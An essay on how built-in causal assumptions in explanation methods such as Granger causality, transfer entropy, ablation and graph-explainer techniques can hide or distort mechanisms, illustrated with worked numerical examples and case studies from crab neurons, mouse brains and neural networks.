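# Do causal assumptions built into explanation methods bias what they can find?

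## Explainers, mechanisms and structural assumptions

An explainer is any method that uses data from a system, or access to it, to describe the mechanism behind the system's behaviour. A mechanism is the parts of the system, and the interactions among them, that produce the behaviour. The system may be a neural network, a brain, or something else that people have measured, such as the patients of a hospital or the species in a lake. Explainers differ in what they treat as a cause. Some treat an event as a cause only if it improves the prediction of a later one. Others search for a small group of variables that carries all the available information about a target, and many recent methods for neural networks search for a few active parts among thousands. If the real mechanism does not fit a method's assumptions, the method may miss it or describe it wrongly.

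The problem arises in at least three fields, which work with very different data. One is causal discovery, which tries to work out from measurements of several variables which of them influence which. Its output is a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow stands for the direct influence of one variable on another. Researchers use causal discovery where experiments are impractical. In ecology, for example, *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) explains that natural ecosystems rarely come in enough copies for a proper experiment and that disturbing one on a large scale can have unforeseen effects, while records of species' populations over time are plentiful.

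Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the inner workings of trained neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers in this field have an advantage over other scientists because they can read every number inside the network, change any of them and run it again. But a complete record of billions of small operations explains nothing to a human reader. Neuroscientists have too little data rather than too much, because recordings from scanners or electrodes and the results of perturbations such as electrical stimulation or injury cover only a fraction of what goes on in a brain.

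### Common causes and interventions

A weather example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, illustrates the vocabulary of causal graphs. Air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm breaks. Air pressure is a common cause of the barometer reading and the storm, and the barometer does not cause the storm. The causal graph therefore has one arrow from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to the storm.

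This graph implies that barometer and storm are conditionally independent given pressure. Suppose pressure is low on 30 days in 100. On a low-pressure day, the barometer reads low nine times in ten and, independently of that, a storm comes six times in ten. On any other day, each of these happens one time in ten. A storm then follows about 50% of low readings and only 12% of high ones, so the barometer is a useful predictor. But anyone who already knows that pressure is low should put the chance of a storm at 60%, whatever the barometer reads. In the philosopher David Papineau's phrase, pressure "screens off" the correlation between barometer and storm.

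An intervention is a change that someone imposes from outside. Yuan and Shou use this idea in their definition of cause, under which X causes Y if some externally applied perturbation of X can change Y. Air pressure is a cause of storms by this definition. The barometer reading is not, because if a person forces the barometer's mercury down by hand every morning, storms still come on 25 days in 100, as before.

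### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Researchers often train a program to predict something and then run an explainer on the program. The result can be about the program or about the world its training data came from, and people easily confuse the two. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, gives "Why are most successful applicants male?" as an example of a question about the world. How heavily a hiring program weighs each entry on the application form is a question about the program, and a correct answer to it may not answer the question about the world.

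*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the gap. Suppose Y is the quantity to predict, X₂ is a nuisance variable unrelated to Y, and the measurement X₁ equals Y − X₂. A program that adds X₁ and X₂ recovers Y perfectly, so it gives X₂ a weight of 1. Similarly, in the paper's medical example, a disease may be associated with blood pressure but not with age, yet the program needs age to correct for its effect on normal blood pressure.

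Whether X₂ affects the prediction depends on whether X₁ changes with it. Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, so that X₁ is −2 and the program returns 1. If X₂ had actually been 5 and Y still 1, X₁ would have been −4 and the program would still have returned 1. But if someone changes X₂ to 5 in the input and leaves X₁ at −2, the program returns 3. An explainer that gives X₂ a large weight therefore describes the program's arithmetic correctly, but it is wrong to read that weight as showing that X₂ is associated with the disease. Haufe and colleagues list a wide range of popular methods that assign importance to variables like X₂.

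The assumption that input features vary independently can therefore be right when explaining a program but wrong when explaining the world. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a program that returns its first input and ignores its second, with data in which the two inputs, each 0 or 1, are always equal. They examine a method that scores each input by hiding it and averaging over the values it might have had. If the averaging preserves the correlation in the data, the ignored input gets a score of plus or minus 1/4. If it breaks the correlation, the ignored input correctly gets zero. Breaking the correlation is legitimate here because anyone can run the program on any pair of numbers. Features in the world can't be set freely like this, and Haufe and colleagues trace many misreadings of real data to the assumption that they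 are independent.

The same happens with the assumption that there is no hidden common cause. A program that classifies X-rays responds only to pixels, so the assumption holds for pixels. But doctors want an explanation in terms such as "fluid in the lung", and Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) show in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* how the assumption then fails. One disease may produce two findings, only one of which alters the pixels that the program uses. Both findings are correlated with the program's output because the disease causes both, and the user's list of findings may not include everything relevant.

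### Allowed explanations and four outcomes

A structural assumption is a restriction on the form an explanation may take, fixed before anyone sees the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supplies a formal version, which needs three ingredients: a set H of allowed explanations (all straight lines, say, or all causal graphs without hidden variables), a collection of questions about the system, and a measure of error. For each explanation h in H, let L(h) be the average error of its answers over those questions. The explainer returns

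ĥ = the member of H for which L(h) is smallest.

The choice of H is the structural assumption. A prior is weaker. It weights the possible explanations before the data arrive, which can put an explanation at a disadvantage without ruling it out. *How to Shift Bias* makes the same distinction between "exclusive" and "preferential" bias, and suggests measuring the strength of a preferential bias by the number of examples needed to overcome it.

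Four things can now happen to the true mechanism.

The true mechanism may lie outside H, the set of mechanisms the method can represent. This outcome is called exclusion. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) mentions the standard case, in which a method fits straight lines to data where y = x² and remains inaccurate however much data it receives. Suppose that x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line is then flat, at a height of one third, which implies that x makes no difference to y, when in fact x completely determines y. A million more observations would only fix the height of the line more exactly.

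The mechanism may also lie inside H with a low weight. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a method that can use high powers of x but adds a penalty for each, with larger penalties for higher powers. This favours a straight line unless the data support a curve. In Wilson's tests on three problems of differing complexity, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15, at every size of data set. Enough data can overcome a low prior weight. If the prior odds against the true explanation are 1,000 to 1, and each observation is twice as probable under it as under its rival, ten observations are enough to reverse the odds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. No number of observations can overcome a prior weight of zero. However, some methods add the penalty to the average error over the data,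 and in those methods more data do not change the balance between fit and penalty.

H may also contain both the mechanism and a rival that fits equally well. An explanation is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions rule out all its rivals. The weather example fails this test because three graphs fit the figures given above: pressure drives both barometer and storm; the barometer drives pressure, which drives the storm; or the storm drives pressure, which drives the barometer. All three imply that barometer and storm are independent given pressure, and none implies anything else that could be checked by observing these variables. Forcing the mercury down by hand eliminates the graph that starts with the barometer, and the order of events eliminates the one that starts with the storm. The same problem arises with neural networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*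 (2025) reports many different circuits (subsets of a network's components and connections) that each reproduced a small network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit.

More of the same data does not separate such rivals, but a new kind of test can. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares them to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Shrinking H until one candidate remains also gives a unique answer, but it may rule out the true candidate.

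Distortion occurs when the mechanism lies outside H and the method returns the nearest allowed substitute. If x runs from 0 to 1 in the earlier example, y = x², the best straight line now has a slope of 1 and accounts for about 94% of the variation in y. A researcher would be satisfied with this fit, but the line wrongly implies that each equal step in x adds the same amount to y. At x = 2, it gives 1.8, while the true value is 4.

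Distortion is the hardest of the four to notice. The flat line leaves all the variation in y unexplained, which should alert the analyst. A mechanism with a low weight often becomes apparent when the answer shifts as the data grow, and rivals that fit equally well tend to turn up when the analyst repeats the analysis from a different starting point. A distorted explanation can fit well and stay the same as data accumulate and across runs. It also has the form the researcher expected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sensibly recommends that researchers always report the error that remains for the best member of H, but that error covers only the questions asked, so the straight line passes this check if the questions cover only the range between 0 and 1.

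A blind spot is a mechanism that an explainer cannot report, or will report only in a wrong form, because of a structural assumption. Exclusion and distortion create blind spots. A low prior weight does not, although with little data its practical effect may be much the same.

### Whether the output would have differed

When an explainer finds no mechanism, there may be none, or the method may have been unable to report it. We can tell these cases apart by asking whether the output would have differed had the mechanism been there. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo develops the principle behind this question in *Severe Testing* (2025), arguing that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have exposed its flaws, if it had any. By this standard, the flat line is no evidence that x has no effect, because the method would produce the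 same line whether y equals x² or merely scatters at random around one third.

Mayo discusses an example from her opponents van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers that bears on the choice of H. It compares the hypothesis that all swans are black with the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white. A single white swan refutes the first, so the second wins by an infinite margin. Mayo objects that nobody has ruled out that 30% of swans are white. The better of two hypotheses can still be very poorly tested, and an explainer that returns the best member of H has compared it only with the other members.

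Explanation methods can also report mechanisms that aren't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis returned brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks with random weights, where several popular explainers return plausible accounts of mechanisms the networks never learned. An explainer's output is therefore evidence for a mechanism only if the output would have been different without it.

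### Two starting positions

On one view, causal assumptions distort explanation, and researchers should impose as few of them as they can. Wilson takes a similar position on prediction, arguing that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable because any solution that could describe the data deserves some support. Wilson's evidence includes a comparison of models with a built-in symmetry and models with only a bias towards it. The models with only a bias often did as well when the symmetry was exact and clearly better when it was approximate. This result concerns predictive accuracy, and it applies only partly to explanation because a model can predict well and still be opaque. Joshi and colleagues raise a more directly relevant worry, that requiring explanations to respect patterns humans find natural may lead researchers to overlook structure that matters to a network's behaviour.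 Karimi reports a more radical doubt, that causal graphs may be the wrong form for explanations, since people explain physical events in terms of objects, forces and friction.

The opposing view is that explanation without causal assumptions is incoherent. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) credits the computer scientist Tom Mitchell with the argument that data alone give no basis for choosing among the generalisations that fit them, and Yuan and Shou note that even tests known as "model-free" rest on assumptions. Karimi goes further and offers a proof that any causal model that differs from the true one will give a wrong answer to at least one basic question about the data, the model or its decisions. The conclusion depends mostly on the proof's assumption that any two different models give different answers to at least one of these questions. The proof makes the true causal model the standard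 for a complete explanation, but it does not show whether any particular assumption brings a researcher closer to that model. Karimi acknowledges that causal discovery may return the wrong graph when its assumptions fail.

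## Granger causality: causes as earlier events that improve prediction

X Granger-causes Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what the other available information gives. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed testable definitions of causality for economic records, and researchers in neuroscience and ecology later took up the idea. It requires only measurements of several quantities over time. (Some explainers for neural networks borrow Granger's name but work by removing inputs, not by forecasting.)

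Under Granger's definition, a cause must come before its effect, and its past values must contain information about the effect that no other recorded variable supplies. The method therefore can't detect an influence that lacks either property, however strong it is.

### The definition and a computed score

To test whether X Granger-causes Y, an analyst predicts each value of Y twice, once without the past of X and once with it. Both predictions use the past of Y itself and of every other recorded variable. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two errors:

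F(X→Y) = ln (V_without / V_with)

Here V is the variance, or average squared size, of the prediction errors. Extra information can't make the best possible prediction worse, so the score is positive if the past of X improves the prediction and zero if it doesn't.

Suppose X is a fresh random number at every step, with variance 1, and Y follows the rule

Yₜ = 0.5 Xₜ₋₁ + Eₜ

where E is another random number with variance 1. The past of Y is no help in predicting Y, so V_without is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Anyone who knows the last value of X can subtract its contribution, which leaves V_with = 1. The score is ln 1.25, or about 0.22, and it means that the past of X removes a fifth of the error. In the other direction the score is zero, because nothing predicts X.

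In the usual version of the method, each prediction is a weighted sum of past values, and X Granger-causes Y if any past value of X has a nonzero weight. A more general version drops the weighted sum and asks whether

P(Yₜ | the past of everything) ≠ P(Yₜ | the past of everything except X).

Tests of the general version often use transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of X reduces uncertainty about the next value of Y. The two approaches are equivalent for variables with a normal (bell-curve) distribution. Transfer entropy also handles curved relationships, but it has trouble with causes that act only in combination.

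Both versions are meant to detect direct causes. If X drives Y and Y drives Z, then X does not Granger-cause Z, because the past of Y already contains everything in the past of X that helps predict Z. Yuan and Shou point out that whether a cause counts as direct therefore depends on which variables are recorded. If Y were not recorded, X would count as a direct cause of Z.

A high score supports a causal conclusion only under several assumptions:

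- The record includes every relevant variable.
- The measurements are frequent enough to catch each influence as it happens.
- The statistics of the system, such as averages and variances, stay the same throughout.
- The system has some randomness of its own.
- In the usual version, the relationships are linear.

A linear Granger test can miss a curved relationship, just as the flat line fitted to y = x² does. If Y is the square of the last value of X plus some noise, and X is spread evenly around zero, the linear score is zero. The effects of statistics that change over time are harder to predict. Yuan and Shou warn that the standard tests can fail on such data, and they recommend at least checking that the fitted model's errors are uncorrelated from one moment to the next.

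### Hidden common causes and slow sampling

Suppose rain on a range of hills raises the river on one side after a day and the river on the other side after two. Someone who records only the rivers will find that the first Granger-causes the second. Let daily rainfall have variance 1, with the first river following it exactly and the second having extra noise with variance 1. Including the first river's past reduces the error variance in predicting the second from 2 to 1, so the score is ln 2, or 0.69, three times the score for the real influence computed above. But damming the first river would not affect the second. If the analyst adds the rainfall record, the score drops to zero, because rainfall two days ago already gives the best prediction.

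Slow sampling can hide real links and create false ones. Suppose X drives Y and Y drives Z, each after one step, with new noise of variance 1 added at each stage, and X is a fresh random number every time. Measuring at every step recovers this chain correctly. Measuring only at every second step misses both links, because the value of X that influenced the current Y was not recorded, and neither was the value of Y that influenced the current Z. The value of X from two steps back was recorded, however, and it reduces the error variance for Z from 3 to 2. The analysis therefore returns a single direct link from X to Z, with a score of 0.41, and Y appears to have no part in the mechanism.

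Granger knew of both problems. In his 1969 paper, he discusses cases in which two variables seem to cause each other instantaneously, and suggests that this often happens because the data were recorded too slowly or included too few variables.

Faster sampling does not always solve the problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction*, simulated two neurons, one of which drove the other. When they measured every 0.5 milliseconds, the Granger causality score in the true direction was about 80 times the score in the false one. As they lengthened the interval, the true score rose and fell, coming close to zero about every 2 milliseconds, although the connection never changed. The score also shrank towards zero as the interval became very short. An experimenter who chose an interval where the score was near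 zero would conclude that the neurons were unconnected.

### Regular rhythms and noisy measurements

The need for randomness is less obvious than the need for complete records. Let x repeat the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, and let y copy x one step later:

x: 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 …

y: 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 …

By construction, x is the only thing that drives y. But y repeats every four steps, so anyone who has seen one full cycle of y can predict the rest without error. The past of x cannot improve that prediction, so we treat the score as zero, although the formula strictly gives 0/0. A longer record would not help, because it would only repeat the same cycle.

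Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, defend a zero score in cases of this kind. Hu and colleagues had criticised the measure with an example in which the past of one variable completely determines another. Barrett and Barnett reply that the second variable is then redundant and has no independent influence, so zero is the right answer. This is consistent as a claim about prediction, but it conflicts with the definition of a cause in terms of interventions. If x is forced to 1 at an unusual moment, y will follow one step later, so the zero is not evidence that x has no effect on y.

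Small irregularities in x make its influence on y detectable. Suppose x takes the wrong value at random on one step in a hundred, and y copies these mistakes and has a little noise of its own, with variance 0.01. With a long enough record, the rhythm can still be predicted from the past of y, but the mistakes can't, and they add about 0.01 to the error variance. Including the past of x makes the mistakes predictable, and the score rises from zero to about 0.69. The mechanism is the same as before, but all the evidence for it comes from the steps where x takes the wrong value. Convergent cross-mapping, a rival method, makes the opposite assumption, that the system is mostly deterministic.

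Noise in the measuring instrument has a different effect, because it carries no information about the system and can create false links. This can happen with two imprecise thermometers in the same room. The average of their readings is a better estimate of the temperature than either reading alone, so the past of each thermometer improves the prediction of the other. If the temperature varies from day to day with variance 1 and each reading has an error of variance 1, predicting a reading from one earlier reading by the same thermometer that day leaves an error variance of 1.5. Adding the other thermometer's earlier reading reduces this to 1.33. That gives a score of 0.12 in both directions, although neither thermometer influences the other.

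Yuan and Shou tested the balance between the two kinds of noise in simulations of two species, one of which affects the other. When there was no noise, a standard software package correctly rejected the data as unsuitable. As measurement noise increased, the randomness in the populations often had to increase as well for the method to find the right answer. Yuan and Shou know of no reliable way to distinguish the two kinds of noise in real data without already knowing the form of the system's equations.

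### The crab's pyloric circuit

The pyloric circuit of the crab *Cancer borealis* offers a test on real neurons. The circuit is part of a cluster of 26 nerve cells and drives a filter in the gut that passes small food particles on and holds larger ones back for chewing. Its neurons fire in a fixed order about once a second, first a pacemaker group called PD, then a single neuron called LP, then a group called PY. Earlier researchers had worked out the wiring by recording from inside the cells and deleting cells one at a time. Of the six possible synapses (junctions through which one neuron acts on another) between PD, LP and PY, five exist, and all five are inhibitory. The missing one is from PY to PD.

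Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, applied the linear method to recordings of 3 to 10 seconds from four crabs. They converted the spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) into smooth firing rates, and based each prediction on the previous 400 milliseconds, about 40% of a cycle. They kept this window short because, as with the 1, 0, 0, 0 pattern, a neuron's own past over a full cycle predicts its future so well that data from other neurons can't improve the prediction.

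In all four animals, the method reported links from PD to LP, LP to PY and PY to PD. The first two are real, but the third does not exist. The method also missed three real synapses: LP to PD, PY to LP and PD to PY. It was right about only two of the six possible connections, while guessing that every group connects to every other would have been right about five. The three reported links form a ring that simply follows the order in which the groups fire.

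Kispersky and colleagues attributed the false link to the circuit's rhythm, and their simulations support this. They simulated three neurons with the same wiring but irregular firing. The method now found four of the five real connections, narrowly missed the fifth (p = 0.06) and found no significant link where none existed (p = 0.33). They also examined 84 models that represented the circuit more realistically, none with a synapse from PY to PD. The average score for this absent synapse was 0.22 in the 29 models with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the 55 with an abnormal one. Typical scores in the real recordings were about 0.2, so the false link was no weaker than a genuine one would be.

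Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, attribute the failure more broadly to the robustness of nervous systems, which keep working when parts of them fail. Because vertebrate robustness comes partly from redundant neurons, Srinivasan and Stevens expect the method to find false connections in vertebrate brains too, and probably more often. They may be right, but the crab experiments do not test this. The method gave almost entirely correct results on the irregular model, which had the same wiring as the rhythmic circuit, and this suggests that the rhythm caused the failure.

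Two years later, several of the same researchers recovered the wiring from spikes alone (Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues, 2013, *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity*). They replaced the linear model of firing rates with a point-process model, which gives the probability of a spike at each instant as a nonlinear function of all recent spikes. They also estimated how strongly each spike in one neuron raises or lowers the chance of a spike in another, and measured the connection by adding up this influence over the following tenth of a second rather than by how much it improves prediction.

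With both changes, the missing PY-to-PD connection came out as the weakest of the six in all four data sets. Neither change was enough alone. The point-process model with a Granger score never ranked it last, and the linear model with the new measure of strength did so in two data sets. The original combination of a linear model and a Granger score failed at every setting tested.

Even the successful version did not show by itself that a connection was missing. All six connections were highly statistically significant, and Gerhard and colleagues removed the weakest, PY to PD, using a threshold based on prior knowledge of how many connections to expect. They did find that this connection was significantly weaker than the next weakest, and that their model still produced the rhythm after they set it to zero. But a researcher who didn't know the wiring might reasonably have kept all six.

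The three connections that the earlier study missed also call for caution. All of them run against the order of firing, and the model rated them as strongly inhibitory because the receiving neuron never fired in the time window after the sending neuron spiked. Inhibition would produce this silence, but so might a rhythm in which the receiving neuron was not due to fire until later. Interpreting the silence as inhibition is correct for this circuit, where the synapses are known to exist, but might not be correct for another.

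Experiments with drugs provide better evidence because they change the circuit from outside. When the researchers blocked most of the inhibitory synapses with picrotoxin, the estimated strengths of the five real connections fell by 85% on average, as expected. They also used caesium chloride, which does not act directly on the synapses but blocks a current inside the neurons that helps them recover from inhibition. The estimated strengths of the real connections rose sharply. Gerhard and colleagues had predicted this rise because inhibition has more effect on a neuron that recovers less easily. The model therefore measures the combined effect of a synapse and the neuron that receives it, so a change in its estimates could come from either.

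The most recent of the three analyses used a simulated circuit. Shorten, Spinney and Lizier (2021), in *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, argue that the usual way of calculating transfer entropy loses too much information. It divides time into bins and records whether a spike fell in each. With a practical amount of data, bins narrow enough to capture precise timing can cover only a short stretch of the past, while wider bins reach further back but lose that precision. Their method works directly with the intervals between spikes.

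Precise timing matters in this circuit for two reasons. First, PY always fires just before PD, so an analyst can rule out the apparent link from PY to PD only by accounting fully for PD's own rhythm and LP's influence. Second, the real connection from LP to PD is hard to detect, because PD keeps firing whatever LP does and LP only shifts the timing slightly. Across nine simulations, the continuous-time method missed two real connections and made no other errors. The version with 50-millisecond bins falsely detected a link from PY to PD in all nine.

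Shorten and colleagues found the same contrast in an artificial example with a common cause. One process triggered two others after different delays, and the analysis included all three. The method with bins still reported a link between the two effects in all ten runs, so recording a common cause does not help if the analysis discards the details of its timing. In another test, on a simulated neuron with many inputs, the same method became worse with more data. When the neuron had fired 1,000 times or more, the method reported an influence from an unconnected input in all 30 runs.

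The three studies show that the PY-to-PD link came from the assumptions of the analysis, because the link weakened or disappeared under other assumptions. Repeating the original analysis in four animals did not expose the error, because it gave the same wrong ring each time. However, the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the studies also used different data. Kispersky and colleagues used a few seconds of data per animal, Gerhard and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for stable estimates, and Shorten and colleagues had 20,000 spikes from each receiving neuron in a fully recorded simulation. Shorten and colleagues state that their results should match the wiring only under ideal conditions, including a complete record of the circuit and the assumption that every real connection leaves a statistical trace.

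All three groups also knew the right answer in advance. Gerhard and colleagues used one check that would work without that knowledge: they let the fitted model run on its own. The linear model's activity began to diverge after two seconds, while the point-process model kept up the rhythm for at least 500 seconds in nine runs out of ten. A researcher could have seen from this test that the linear model was unsuitable, but passing it would not prove that a model had the right connections.

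### Effect, mechanism and information flow

Defenders of Granger causality also make a more general reply to the crab results: nobody should expect the score to describe synapses. In the 84 realistic models, Kispersky and colleagues found no relationship between the strength of a synapse and its score. Barrett and Barnett argue that this kind of mismatch follows from the score's design. The score measures an effect, which is how much taking X into account improves the prediction of Y, and measuring mechanism would require a different method.

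In the example at the start, Y receives half the last value of X, and the score is 0.22. If the variance of X rises to 4, the score rises to 0.69 because X now accounts for more of the variation in Y, although the rule connecting them stays the same. If someone records X in units ten times smaller, the weight in the equation falls from 0.5 to 0.05 but the score does not change. Barrett and Barnett regard it as an advantage that the score does not depend on the units, and it is one for comparing effects.

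The argument resurfaced in 2017, when Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critique of Granger causality in neuroscience. They objected to what the score leaves out and to how researchers estimate it, commonly by fitting one model with X and a separate one without it. Even if the full model needs only a few past values, the model without X may need infinitely many. Including too few biases the estimate, while including many makes it vary widely from sample to sample.

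Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, replied that the critique relied on an outdated formulation. They repeated its simulations with a newer technique that fits only the full model and calculates the reduced model's error from it, and the estimates closely followed the true values. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, obtained similar results and noted that their widely used software already avoided the problem. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, accepted this but added that many analysts still fit two models, probably without knowing the risk.

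The second complaint survives better estimation. In a linear system, the score from X to Y does not depend on Y's own dynamics. Suppose that Y in the earlier example also retains 90% of its previous value at each step. Its own past now predicts it fairly well, but the errors with and without X are still 1 and 1.25, so the score remains 0.22. Yet the consequences of an intervention have changed a great deal. If someone raises X by 1 and holds it there, Y used to rise by 0.5 and now eventually rises by 5. (The realistic crab models are not linear, which is presumably why the properties of the receiving neuron did affect their scores.)

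Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious defect because neuroscientists often want to know why a brain region oscillates at a particular frequency, and the region's own dynamics are part of the reason. Faes and colleagues confirmed the finding in a simulation where the receiver resonated at 10, 30 or 50 cycles per second and the Granger profile was identical each time. They consider this "absolutely reasonable" for a measure of the share of the receiver's activity that comes from the sender. An analyst who wants the absolute amount can multiply this share by the strength of the receiver's activity at each frequency. This recovers the missing information, but only if the analyst reports the receiver's activity alongside the score.

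Barnett and colleagues distinguish "directed information flow", which Granger causality measures, from physical mechanism, which has to be studied with a method such as dynamic causal modelling. That method compares a small number of detailed hypotheses about a circuit, and each needs independent support, so it is poorly suited to exploration. Granger causality assumes much less, so it can be used on data about which little is known. Stokes and Purdon accept the distinction in principle but doubt that researchers will keep to it in practice, because those who need to say what their results mean will tend to describe information flow as a mechanism.

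I find this worry persuasive where researchers use the scores to draw a wiring diagram.

 The crab ring would be a harmless summary of firing order if nobody took its arrows for synapses.

### A brain-wide study of expectation in mice

*Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) uses Granger causality in an argument about mechanism. The researchers trained mice to report whether a pattern appeared on the left or the right of a screen. The chance that it would appear on the right switched between 20% and 80% every 20 to 100 trials, without any signal, and the mice learned to use this. "Prior information" here means the animal's expectation about the next trial. Using electrodes, the researchers found traces of this expectation in about 30% of 242 brain regions, including regions that handle the earliest stages of vision.

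They then tested whether the expectation travels between regions. For each region, they estimated the expectation from neural activity in ten successive 50-millisecond bins before the pattern appeared, then tested pairs of regions for Granger causality. On average, it was significant in 35.9% of directed pairs in the electrode recordings and 71.6% in a separate imaging dataset recorded at 15 frames a second. Loops were also more common than they would be by chance. Findling and colleagues conclude that reciprocal loops carry the expectation between regions, and that this supports a theory in which the whole brain takes part in combining expectations with evidence.

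To test for chance, they compared each score with scores from 1,000 artificial sessions, which paired the real neural activity with sequences of patterns that the mouse had never seen. This guards against slow drift in the recordings, which can look like a shared signal. It protects less against a real signal that two regions both receive from a third. The mouse had no expectations matching the artificial sequences, so the regions had none to share, and the comparison can't show how large a score such sharing would produce.

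The thermometer example suggests that two regions could appear to communicate when each only carries a noisy copy of the same expectation. Each copy can improve the prediction of the other, which produces significant links in both directions. Bins of 50 milliseconds may also be too wide to establish which region leads, since Shorten and colleagues cite evidence that spike timing matters down to a millisecond or less. The loops may still exist, and these problems don't affect the finding that many regions carry the expectation. To establish that the regions pass it to one another, researchers would need to disturb one region and see whether the expectation changes in the next.

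## Removing one part at a time

Disturbing a part directly is much easier in an artificial neural network than in a mouse's brain. Ablation means removing or neutralising a part of a system and measuring the change in its output. Researchers usually ablate one part, restore it and go on to the next, because this takes only one test per part. The procedure assumes that removing any part that matters will visibly change the output even while all the other parts keep working, which is not true of a mechanism with backups.

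### From forecasts to deletions

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, adapted Granger's idea to the inputs of a trained program. They argue that two of Granger's requirements, that causes come first and that the data are complete, hold automatically for a program, because the inputs always precede the output and nothing else influences it. Time then drops out of the definition, and the score of an input is

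Δᵢ = (loss without input i) − (loss with all inputs)

where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. If an image classifier has a loss of 0.2 on a photograph, and a loss of 0.7 when someone masks the dog's head, the head scores 0.5. CXPlain divides each score by the total so that they add up to 1, then trains a second network to predict the scores, which makes later explanations fast.

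The argument deals with those two requirements, but deleting an input adds new assumptions. A program needs a value for every input, so "without input i" means "with a stand-in for input i". Schwab and Karlen suggest using zero, if zero has no special meaning in the data, or the average over the data set.

The value used to replace a removed part can decide the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ablated 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the original 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions, the preference hardly changed. These neurons have nearly the same value whatever the question. The model apparently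 needs that constant value, and there is no sign that the neurons hold information about any particular city.

Deletion also requires choosing the right size of part. Schwab and Karlen recommend removing patches of adjacent pixels from a large image, because removing a single pixel is unlikely to have much effect. This works because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and are easy to identify. The approach is harder to apply inside a network, where nobody knows in advance which parts duplicate one another.

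### Gem's five steps

*Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) uses the same score for programs whose input is a graph, such as a molecule drawn as atoms (nodes) joined by bonds (edges). Its method, Gem, looks for a small subgraph that causes the program's prediction. Each of Gem's five steps adds an assumption.

1. Gem scores every edge by the loss without it minus the loss with it. Lin and colleagues state the assumption behind this step, which is that the choice of one edge is conditionally independent of the choice of the others.
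2. It goes through the edges from the lowest score to the highest, deleting each and recomputing the loss. If the loss does not rise, the edge stays out for good. This assumes that the order of deletion does not matter.
3. It keeps the K most important of the remaining edges. This assumes that the cause is compact and that the analyst can guess its size. For real molecules, Lin and colleagues tried values of K from 15 to 30.
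4. Where the analyst asks for it, Gem keeps only the largest connected piece whenever a deletion splits the graph. This suits molecules if a single chemical group is responsible, but it rules out a mechanism made of two separate groups. Lin and colleagues advise against the rule for graphs of cells in tumour tissue, where the explanation may be scattered.
5. It trains a generator, a second network that learns to produce such subgraphs directly. This assumes that explanations of new cases will resemble those of the training cases.

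The last step lowers the accuracy of predictions made from the subgraphs. On a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the 15-edge subgraphs from the deletion procedure were enough for a correct prediction in 90.7% of cases, compared with 66.3% for the generator's subgraphs on test molecules.

Lin and colleagues warn that edges in a graph are correlated and that applying Granger's idea directly "may lead to incorrectly detected causal relations". They introduced rules such as connectedness partly to reduce this risk. Gem did well on artificial graphs with a known answer. In one example, a node's label depended on its place in a small house-shaped pattern. Gem picked out the house, while a rival method included a node outside it. However, the main accuracy measure is based on the program's prediction when given only the extracted subgraph, and more than one subgraph could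 pass this test.

In *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, Nguyen, Boersma and Acar (2025) use a version of Gem to explain why a program flags a wallet as suspected fraud. They trained the program on a graph of about 200,000 Bitcoin transactions and 820,000 wallets. Their method removes nearby edges one at a time and reports the ten with the highest scores that form a connected subgraph. The program gave one wallet an 84% probability of being fraudulent. With only the ten chosen edges left in the neighbourhood, the probability was 89%, which Nguyen and colleagues take as proof that those edges primarily drove the decision.

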